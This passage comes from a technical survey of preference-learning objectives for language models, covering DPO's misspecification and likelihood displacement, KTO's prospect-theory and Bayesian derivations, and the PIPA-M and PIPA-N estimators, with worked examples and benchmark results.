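The idea of an implicit distribution has another problem for text, because long sentences have low probabilities. Under the Luce rule, even an annotator whose distribution consists of long sentences will tend to choose short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues built such an annotator from a language model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and it preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, this fell to 5%. Unless the choice rule includes this adjustment, the distribution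 of what someone would choose differs from the distribution of what they would write.

The paper's most practical result concerns data from people who disagree. Suppose one person likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison. Even if each person follows Bradley–Terry, the mixture may not, and a single set of scores that fits the combined choices may describe neither person. For example, let the first person's preferences for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee be in the ratio 100 : 50 : 1 and the second person's 1 : 50 : 100, with half of the comparisons from each. Lukewarm coffee then beats iced coffee 66% of the time, because the first person prefers iced by only 2 to 1 while the second prefers lukewarm by 50 to 1. It beats hot coffee by the same margin. A single Bradley–Terry distribution fitted to these comparisons gives lukewarm coffee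 49%, although each person's own distribution gives it 33%. DPO with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1 would produce a model that chooses it 99.7% of the time.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same failure in their simple simulation, where the fitted model missed both peaks, and in a language model. For the language model, they simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, and trained on a mixture of their choices. The model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model correctly wrote both. A method for separating the two annotators without knowing their identities worked in the simple simulation but not for the language model.

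### When the network cannot fit every preference

All of these results assume a model that can represent any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't set each log-ratio separately. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then fits the reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, among those the network can express as β log(m/ref). Closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the network can express the true reward. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, and its result depends on which comparisons the trainer collected.

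Their counterexample has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter θ:

m = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (1 + e^θ + e^(−θ))

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising θ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. Suppose nearly all the data compare answer 1 with answer 3. The true reward difference is 1, and the model's implicit difference is βθ, so DPO sets θ = 1/β. This fits the data almost perfectly, but it makes answer 2, the best one, less likely than under the reference model, because the model cannot raise the probability of answer 1 without lowering that of answer 2.

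If nearly all the data compare answers 1 and 2 instead, the true difference is −1 and the implicit one is 2βθ, so DPO sets θ = −1/(2β) and answer 2 gains. At β = 1 the results are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 and 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
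| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons with no labelling errors. RLHF avoids the problem here because it weights all three answers by how often the model generates them, regardless of which pairs the annotators saw. This assumes an accurate reward model, but a reward model is also a network with limited capacity, so in practice RLHF has its own misspecification problem.

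Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, that adds one adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. These numbers can account for preferences that the network cannot express. To keep them from also fitting preferences that the network can express, AuxDPO requires them to be uncorrelated, under the reference model, with every change in log-probability that a small adjustment of the parameters can produce. In the counterexample, this constraint gives answers 1 and 2 the same extra number. Up to a constant, the true rewards are (1, 2, 0), which split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the network and (1.5, 1.5, 0) for the extra numbers. So θ is −1/(2β) whatever the mix of comparisons.

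At β = 1 this gives an average reward of 2.20, which is safe but well below the 2.42 from RLHF. The proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF holds only for large β, where the model stays close to the reference. This is a limitation because people often train with β = 0.1.

The experiments are still encouraging. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry. They also trained it on MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy was 25.37% before training.

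| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

DPOP is a version of DPO with an added penalty for lowering the probability of accepted answers. A second test measured how often a model gave the accepted answer a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO did better than AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when Gopalan and colleagues trained only a small part of the network, as expected if limited capacity is the problem. The theory less readily explains why AuxDPO helps most when the training and test data differ. For large models, the method enforces its constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, so some of the gain may come from its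 extra variables fitting noisy labels.

### Why accepted answers can become less likely

The probability of accepted answers often falls during DPO training, even though DPO is meant to teach the model to give them. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the accepted and rejected answers. If log m(y⁺) falls by 2 and log m(y⁻) falls by 10, the gap grows by 8 and the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of accepted answers between the start and end of training, while the loss also falls.

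If every answer had its own adjustable score, a training step on one pair would always make the accepted answer more likely. Displacement during training comes from shared parameters. Imagine a network that places three words on a scale of negativity, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and can only favour one end of the scale or the other. To prefer "No" to "Never", it has to favour the less negative end. One such step might change the scores (log-probabilities before rescaling) by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never":

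| | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

"No" is now about 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8, so the loss has fallen. But "No" has lost much of its probability, nearly all of it to "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in real networks, which represent words by vectors with thousands of components. For one-word answers, the words that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the accepted word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, that difference may have little to do with the meaning they share.

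They tested this on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Each figure is the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs. Researchers had previously attributed such falls to long answers or to interference between many training examples, but neither was present here.

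For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal representations of the two answers. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in this score. Training on the most similar pairs greatly reduced the probability of the accepted answers, while training on the least similar pairs increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the reductions.

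Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written both answers in each pair. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, the refusal rate rose instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals by less.

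Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the loss itself also fails to determine a single distribution, even for a model that can represent any distribution. Most preference datasets contain only two answers to each prompt. Suppose the data in the three-answer example compared only A and B. At β = 1, DPO would then make A 2.5 times as likely as B but leave the probability of C undetermined. The distributions (0.57, 0.23, 0.20) and (0.07, 0.03, 0.90) would have the same loss. The KL penalty in RLHF covers all answers, so it would differ between them.

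Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each of those answers adds m log(m/ref) to the penalty, where m is its probability under the model and ref is its probability under the reference. This term is smallest when m is ref/e, about 37% of the reference probability. The model can move probability to answers outside the dataset without penalty. If at least one of them has as high a reward as any answer in the dataset, the best model under this objective gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. The usual RLHF objective leads to the same loss, so this doesn't prove that DPO training ends at such a solution, but the loss doesn't rule it out. Whether training ends there depends on the network and the optimiser. Pipano and colleagues propose a different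 penalty, which is smallest when the model matches the reference, and report that the resulting method, SquaredPO, reduces displacement and performs about as well as DPO.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a model with 410 million parameters gave less probability to both accepted and rejected answers after DPO, and more to outputs it already favoured. *ACPO* (2026) reports a milder case in models that handle images and text. The implicit reward of accepted answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means that accepted answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so this wouldn't count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition, although *ACPO* treats it as such.

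A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always harmful, because a question put to a chatbot usually has many good answers and the probability may move to one of those. Harm is more likely in maths, where few solutions are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make maths and reasoning worse, and suggests displacement as a reason. Wang and colleagues also saw the log-ratio of correct solutions fall in their DPO runs, but not when they used labels for individual steps.

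Many of the proposed remedies add an SFT term to the loss. Afanasyev and Iov combine a small SFT term with a penalty on very low probabilities for the tokens of rejected answers, which are often fluent and partly right. If β = 1 and rejected answers are assumed to come from the reference model, the joint log-likelihood of a pair and its label is the SFT objective plus a constant. DPO alone maximises the conditional log-likelihood of the label given the pair, so DPO with an SFT term maximises a weighted sum of the joint and conditional log-likelihoods of one model. The joint part increases with the probability of the accepted answer, so making both answers in a pair less likely now worsens the SFT part of the loss even when it improves the DPO part.

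## KTO as a probability objective for single labelled answers

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt because its loss compares their log-ratios. KTO compares the log-ratio of one answer with a reference point, so a single labelled answer is enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the reference point from prospect theory. Li, Wang and Liu later derived the same formula from Bayes' rule, as the average probability that a certain model gives to the labels. KTO therefore differs from maximum likelihood, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the logarithm, KTO lost most of its advantage over DPO.

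### From gambles to answers

Prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point z₀. Each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the sums that people would accept in place of various gambles:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀
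v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

The median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Winning $100 then has a value of about 58, winning $200 a value of 106, and losing $100 a value of −129. The full theory also describes how people distort probabilities, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave this out because someone reading a model's answer doesn't see the probabilities of the other possible answers.

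In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio of the answer, r(y) = log[m(y)/ref(y)], where m is the trained model. The reference point is the average log-ratio of the answers that the model itself would write:

z₀ = Σ m(y) · log[m(y)/ref(y)] = KL(m‖ref)

DPO fits the same scheme if the reference point is the log-ratio of the rejected answer.

The power function made training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function instead, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses. The value of an answer is

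λ_D · σ(β(r(y) − z₀)) if accepted
λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r(y))) if rejected

and the loss is the weight, λ_D or λ_U, minus this value. The letters stand for "desirable" and "undesirable". Suppose again that training raises the probability of "£8" from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers that of "£6" to 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and z₀ is 0.19. With β and both weights at 1, the accepted "£8" has a value of σ(0.28) = 0.57 and the rejected "£6" a value of σ(1.11) = 0.75. Both were 0.5 before training. A larger β makes the value level off sooner. The usual setting is 0.1, as in DPO.

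KTO's link with psychology is fairly loose. Tversky and Kahneman's λ applies to any outcome below the reference point, but KTO's weights depend on the label, whether the log-ratio is above or below that point. Both weights are 1 by default, which gives no loss aversion. When the numbers of accepted and rejected answers, n_D and n_U, are unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which λ_D·n_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U·n_U. If anything, this favours gains, although they suggest giving losses more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also accept that people almost certainly don't value text as they value money. Prospect theory is therefore better seen as the source of KTO's design than as evidence that KTO works.

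### Estimating the reference point

An exact z₀ would require the model to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow, so the KTO code reuses the answers in the current batch. It pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer, then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the code replaces it with zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. For example, log-ratios of −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0 average −0.1, so the code sets z₀ to 0.

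Using the correctly matched answers would take less computation, but they are often deliberately good or bad examples, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large, whether positive or negative. The drawback of mismatched answers is that a model would hardly ever write them. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the estimate as biased but convenient. If the reference model comes from SFT on the same accepted answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and they suggest that the trainer can then skip it and set z₀ to 0.

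Training treats z₀ as a constant, so the gradient ignores how changes to the parameters affect z₀. This complicates the intuition behind the method. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that if a model raises the log-ratio of a good answer in a blunt way, it also raises the KL divergence and makes no progress, so it has to learn exactly what makes the answer good. But with z₀ held constant, every accepted answer pushes its own probability up and every rejected answer pushes its own down, and z₀ changes only the strength of the push.

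### The same formula from Bayes' rule

Li, Wang and Liu prove that the KTO objective also follows from a model of labels. As in their account of DPO, let the trained model m describe the accepted answers and the reference model describe the rejected ones. If s is the share of accepted answers, the chance of acceptance from Bayes' rule can be written as

p(c=1|y) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − s)/s] · [ref(y)/m(y)])

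Now add the assumption that the log odds of rejection, log[(1 − s)/s], equal the KL divergence z₀. Then (1 − s)/s is e^(z₀), and ref(y)/m(y) is e^(−r(y)), so

p(c=1|y) = 1 / (1 + e^(z₀ − r(y))) = σ(r(y) − z₀)

The probability of rejection is one minus this, or σ(z₀ − r(y)). These two probabilities are the values that KTO gives to accepted and rejected answers when β and both weights are 1. Maximising the average value is therefore the same as maximising the average of p(c|x, y) over the data.

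As with DPO, the theorem does not include β. If β is not 1, the formula describes the distribution q(y) ∝ m(y)^β · ref(y)^(1−β) instead of m.

### The implied share of accepted answers

Solving the assumption about the odds for s gives s = 1/(1 + e^KL):

| KL divergence from the reference | Implied share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

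The implied share can't exceed one half, even for a prompt where graders accept nine answers in ten. It also falls as the model moves away from the reference, although the labels in the dataset stay the same. For a given KL divergence, a β between 0 and 1 brings the share closer to one half but never above one half. Li, Wang and Liu consider the assumption heuristic and unnatural.

The implied share is roughly right if the reference model writes the answers, a program accepts the correct ones, training produces exactly the distribution of correct answers, and the share s of the reference model's answers that are correct is small. Training then makes each correct answer 1/s times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log(1/s) and the implied share is s/(1 + s). For a problem that the reference model solves once in ten attempts, that is 0.09, close to the true 0.1. For a problem it solves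 nine times in ten, it is 0.47, far below the true 0.9. (In this case the reference model describes all the answers, so the theorem's other assumption is false.) KTO as people run it loses even the agreement at small s, because it uses one estimate of z₀ for every prompt in a batch. After SFT on the same data, that estimate is near zero, so the implied share is about one half for every prompt.

Pairs avoid the problem because the share cancels out of DPO's loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the related point that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves every preference unchanged but alters the value of each answer. In the model of labels, the constant changes the odds of acceptance, which can be inferred from single labels but not from comparisons.

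### Averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a forecaster gives heads a probability of q, the average probability given to the actual result is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so maximising it favours certainty. Maximum likelihood instead maximises the average log probability, 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest at the true frequency, q = 0.6.

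KTO has the same property. In the example with answers A, B and C, graders accept half of all answers. Accepted copies of A make up 30% of the data and rejected copies 20%. For B the figures are 15% and 15%, and for C they are 5% and 15%. With equal weights and β = 1, the average value is

0.5 + 0.1 · σ(r(A) − z₀) − 0.1 · σ(r(C) − z₀)

Answer B drops out because its accepted and rejected copies cancel. The rest increases with the probability of A and decreases with the probability of C, so for any fixed z₀ the best model always answers A:

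| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average log-probability of the label, z₀ = 0 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Average probability of the label, with gradients through z₀ | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Average probability of the label, z₀ fixed (KTO) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that treating z₀ as a constant changes the optimum. If training accounted for changes in z₀, concentrating all probability on A would raise the KL divergence and lower the value of A itself, so the best model would sometimes answer B. The KTO optimum doesn't depend on β, whereas in DPO a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Real training runs stop long before such an optimum, often after one pass over the data, so β and the learning rate still matter a great deal.

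KTO therefore does not estimate the distribution of accepted answers, even with unlimited data and a reference model that describes the rejected answers perfectly. The trained model may still be useful, since A is the answer that graders accept most often. However, its answers will be less varied, which matters more for a chatbot than for a maths solver.

By the same calculation, KTO raises the probability of an answer when λ_D times its number of accepted copies exceeds λ_U times its number of rejected copies. With equal weights, the threshold is an acceptance rate of one half. If the data contain ten rejected answers for each accepted one, the recommended weights are λ_U = 1 and a λ_D between 10 and 15, which puts the threshold between 1 in 11 and 1 in 16. At λ_D = 10, the threshold equals the overall share of accepted answers. The weights correct much of the error in the implied share,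 but they are the same for every prompt, and prompts vary in difficulty.

When a program checks the answers, every copy of a given solution gets the same label, so there is no label frequency to estimate, and both objectives push the predicted probability towards 0 or 1. They differ only in how much each example influences training.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

The difference in influence is large. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, that is, the label in the dataset. The push that an example exerts on its own log-probability is proportional to p(1 − p) in KTO, and to 1 − p if the loss uses the logarithm:

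| Probability of the dataset's label | Push in KTO | Push with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

KTO and the log-probability objective treat easy examples alike, but an example that strongly contradicts the model has the greatest influence under the log-probability objective and almost none under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as a possible advantage, since an answer labelled good may have a very low log-ratio because the label is wrong.

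Random mistakes in the labels provide another argument for leaving out the logarithm. The KTO losses for the two possible labels of an answer always add up to 1 when the weights are 1. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, regardless of the answer, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · loss + ε · (1 − loss) = (1 − 2ε) · loss + ε

For a fixed z₀, KTO's loss on noisy labels has the same minimum as its loss on clean labels, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With the logarithm, wrong labels move the minimum. If 20% of the labels in the example were wrong, A would appear to have an acceptance rate of 56% instead of 60%, and C a rate of 35% instead of 25%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for reward models fitted to pairs, which holds even if mistakes in one direction are more common. For single labels, unequal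 error rates would shift KTO's threshold and require different weights. This robustness does not imply accurate estimation, since the minimum that stays the same under noise puts all probability on A.

Disagreement between annotators creates a similar difficulty. Suppose that 60% prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best DPO model may still write B more often than A, and that a KTO update with equal weights always moves the model towards A. But DPO also moves the model towards A. At β = 0.1, it makes A about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference model, so B can remain ahead only if it was more than about 58 times as likely as A to begin with. Comparing DPO's end point with the direction of KTO's update therefore makes the two methods look more different than they are.

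Neglecting hard examples can lead to underfitting, because a correct solution to which the model assigns very low probability may be the kind it should learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a smaller β and more passes over the data to reduce this risk, and they expect DPO to do better than KTO when preferences contain little noise or contradiction. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) instead favours keeping the logarithm in the loss, which it credits with preserving "informative gradients across samples".

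*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tests the trade-off most directly, using SFT. It compares the usual loss, −log p, with −p, where p is the probability the model gives each token in a good answer. The pushes are again proportional to 1 − p and p(1 − p), respectively. On material the model already knew well, −p did clearly better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave the tokens of its maths training data an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning, averaged 36.5% on five maths benchmarks with −p and 22.7% with −log p. Using −log p but skipping tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%, so the lower score with −log p came from training on the unlikely tokens.

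On unfamiliar material the result reversed. On a puzzle about text drawn in decorative fonts, where tokens had an average probability of about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the problems after training with the logarithm and none after training without it. On medical questions, which were moderately familiar, the two losses performed about equally. These experiments use the probability of a token rather than of a label, so they support the argument about KTO only by analogy. They suggest that leaving out the logarithm should help most when the model is already good at the task, and could fail badly when it isn't.

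### The KTO experiments

KTO grew out of an earlier experiment in which Ethayarajh and colleagues tried an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every accepted answer and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which suggested that plain good-or-bad labels might be enough.

They then compared KTO with DPO on seven models, four from the Pythia family (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three from the Llama family (7, 13 and 30 billion). The training data combined three public preference datasets, and for KTO they split each pair into two single answers. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the dataset's SFT targets. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally well at all sizes. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the difference was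 not significant on the Pythia models. The larger Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models sometimes invented whole conversations.

To test whether KTO benefited from paired data, the researchers discarded accepted answers at random before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them removed and λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. In another test, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with ranked replies. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model won 60.0% after DPO and 65.2% after KTO. KTO still reached 63.1% with only one answer kept for each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The margins of error were almost four points, so these differences are suggestive at best. The gap was clearer with human judges, who preferred the KTO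 model's answer to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO.

The largest differences came from training a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the SFT version of Zephyr-β, for one pass over UltraFeedback. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, TyDi QA has questions in many languages, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers to general requests:

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
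|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with the logarithm | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with no logistic function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 8.5 higher on BBH, but 5.3 lower on TyDi QA. On tests of general knowledge and programming, their scores were within a point. Training KTO on one answer per prompt halved the data but lowered its scores by only about three points on each of the reasoning benchmarks, which is good evidence that KTO does not depend on pairs.

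Every GSM8K score in these experiments is a multiple of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. If the test was that size, the 4-point drop from setting z₀ to 0 could easily be chance, and the 11-point drop from adding the logarithm is a little over two standard errors. Adding the logarithm caused a similar drop on BBH, so its effect is less likely to be chance.

### Why the logarithm matters to the likelihood account

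Adding the logarithm to KTO, with equal weights, turns it into the conditional likelihood of the label under the theorem's assumptions (apart from β). This change lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 42.5 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 43.2. Averaged over six benchmarks, KTO scored 39.9, the version with the logarithm 36.4 and DPO 36.1. Nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO therefore came from omitting the logarithm, which is what separates it from maximum likelihood. If KTO worked because it approximates maximum likelihood, adding the logarithm should not have lowered its scores.

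The ablation doesn't show that the logarithm is harmful in every loss for single labels. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, kept the logarithm and changed the reference point. Write u for the reward (β times the log-ratio) of an accepted answer and v for that of a rejected one. The losses are

−log σ(u − δ) for the accepted answer
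−log σ(δ − v) for the rejected answer

where δ lies halfway between the average reward of accepted answers and the average reward of rejected ones. They prove that for any δ the two losses together exceed the DPO loss on the pair. The reason is that

(1 + e^(δ−u)) · (1 + e^(v−δ)) = 1 + e^(v−u) + e^(δ−u) + e^(v−δ)

which is greater than 1 + e^(v−u). Taking logarithms gives the two single-label losses on the left and the DPO loss on the right. Making the single-label losses small therefore makes the DPO loss small as well, and the chosen δ keeps the gap between them narrow.

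Jung and colleagues tested this on models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters with two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH. The logged loss did worse than DPO with δ = 0. Adjusting δ improved it substantially, and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement over SFT on Anthropic-HH. This comparison may understate KTO's performance, because all the methods used the same learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's.

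In the model of labels, δ acts as the log odds of rejection. Unlike KTO's z₀, it can be negative, so the implied share of accepted answers can exceed one half. This suggests that the logarithm performed badly in KTO partly because the assumed share was wrong. A likelihood depends on accurate probabilities, and a wrong share distorts all of them. KTO's plain average depends less on the share, because z₀ affects the size of each update but not its direction.

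PIPA-N keeps the logarithm and the constraint on rejected answers, but the network learns the share of accepted answers instead of having it tied to the KL divergence. Li, Wang and Liu also apply the formula to each token separately, copying the answer's label to all its tokens when individual steps have no labels. The learned share seems to matter, since fixing it at one half in PIPA-M, which also learns it, lowered accuracy from 78.24% to 73.54% on GSM8K and from 51.82% to 47.92% on MATH. The ablation of KTO added the logarithm without either change, so it is evidence against a likelihood for whole answers with KTO's reference point, but much weaker evidence against PIPA-N.

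## The two PIPA estimators, with the prior on all answers or on rejected ones

PIPA-M and PIPA-N both include the logarithm that KTO omits and learn the share of accepted answers from the data. PIPA-M assumes that the reference model gives the distribution of all answers, while PIPA-N assumes that it gives the distribution of rejected answers. If its assumption holds, each estimator converges to the distribution of accepted answers. With the reference model that Wang, Li and Liu use, both overshoot that distribution.

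### Two functions from one network

For a given prompt, let f(y) be the estimated probability of answer y among accepted answers, and let g, a number between 0 and 1, be the estimated share of answers that are accepted. f is the language model that people will use after training, while g is needed only during training.

Wang and colleagues compute both with the same network. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the DeepSeek model they trained), and an output layer, or head, turns this list into probabilities for the next token. They add a second head that computes g from the same list. This head is a small two-layer network ending in a logistic function, and it adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. A frozen reference model supplies ref(y), as in DPO and KTO. PIPA doesn't need the mismatched prompts and answers from which KTO estimates its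 reference point, and Wang and colleagues report that it trains faster than KTO.

Their code applies the formulas below to each token, but the logic is easier to follow for whole answers.

### PIPA-M

The product f(y)·g is the probability that an answer is y and that graders accept it. PIPA-M assumes that y has a total probability of ref(y), so the chance of acceptance is

p(c=1|y) = f(y)·g / ref(y)

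An accepted answer adds −log p to the loss, and a rejected answer adds −log(1 − p), where p is the model's estimate of the answer's chance of acceptance. In the three-answer example, C has a reference probability of 0.2. With f(C) = 0.1 and g = 0.5, p is 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.25, which is correct.

Graders can't accept an answer more often than it occurs, so f(y)·g must not exceed ref(y), but the network doesn't guarantee this. If training raised f(C) to 0.5, the formula would give C an acceptance probability of 1.25, and the loss on a rejected C would include the logarithm of a negative number.

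In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing g by ref(y)/f(y) whenever that ratio is smaller. This makes g depend on the answer, although the share of accepted answers is a property of the prompt. A single g that worked for every answer could not exceed the smallest value of ref(y)/f(y) over all possible texts, which nobody can compute.

They found violations to be rare and used clipping instead. For rejected answers, the code replaces any p above 1 − ε with 1 − ε, where ε is 10⁻⁶ in the conference version and 10⁻¹⁰ in the preprint. This limits the loss on one rejected answer to about 13.8 or 23.0, respectively. Ordinary clipping also sets the gradient to zero beyond the limit, because the clipped value no longer changes with the parameters. A rejected answer with f(y)·g above ref(y) would then have no effect on training, even though the model is most wrong about such answers.

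### PIPA-N

PIPA-N assumes that ref(y) is the probability of y among rejected answers. The probability that an answer is y and that graders reject it is therefore ref(y)·(1 − g), and the odds of acceptance are

p/(1 − p) = f(y)·g / [ref(y)·(1 − g)]

Odds can be any positive number, so p always lies between 0 and 1 and the formula needs no clipping. With f(C) = 0.5, where PIPA-M fails, the odds are 2.5 and the chance of acceptance is 0.71.

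Taking logarithms gives

log odds = log[f(y)/ref(y)] + log[g/(1 − g)]

This has the form of a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the log odds are a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, the intercept. The only input here is the log-ratio, with a weight of 1, and the intercept is the log odds of acceptance for the prompt. The inputs to an ordinary regression are fixed measurements, but here training changes the input by changing the language model.

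### The push on a rejected answer

When training begins, f and the reference model are the same, so both estimators predict acceptance with probability g for every answer to the prompt. Each accepted answer then pushes log f(y) up, and each rejected answer pushes it down. The strength of the push depends on the current prediction:

| Predicted chance of acceptance | PIPA-M, accepted | PIPA-M, rejected | PIPA-N, accepted | PIPA-N, rejected |
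|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In PIPA-M, the push on an accepted answer is the same as in SFT, whatever the value of p. The push on a rejected answer is p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. In PIPA-N, the push is 1 − p on an accepted answer and p on a rejected one, so neither can exceed 1.

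Under both losses the push fades once the model expects graders to reject the answer. Wang and colleagues contrast this with methods that minimise the log-ratio of a rejected answer directly. A log-probability has no lower limit, so direct minimisation would keep pushing with full strength however unlikely the answer became. (They count KTO among these methods, but its logistic function also makes the push fade.)

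The large pushes in PIPA-M are a practical concern because they caused trouble in a closely related method. Higuchi and Suzuki developed Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) from the same constraint on all answers, with the same share for every prompt. If that share is one half, their basic loss is exactly the PIPA-M loss with g fixed at 0.5. They saw sudden gradient spikes during training and, to prevent them, passed the loss on each answer through a second function that flattens large values. Takahashi and colleagues point out that this change removes the guarantee that DDRO converges to the distribution of accepted answers.

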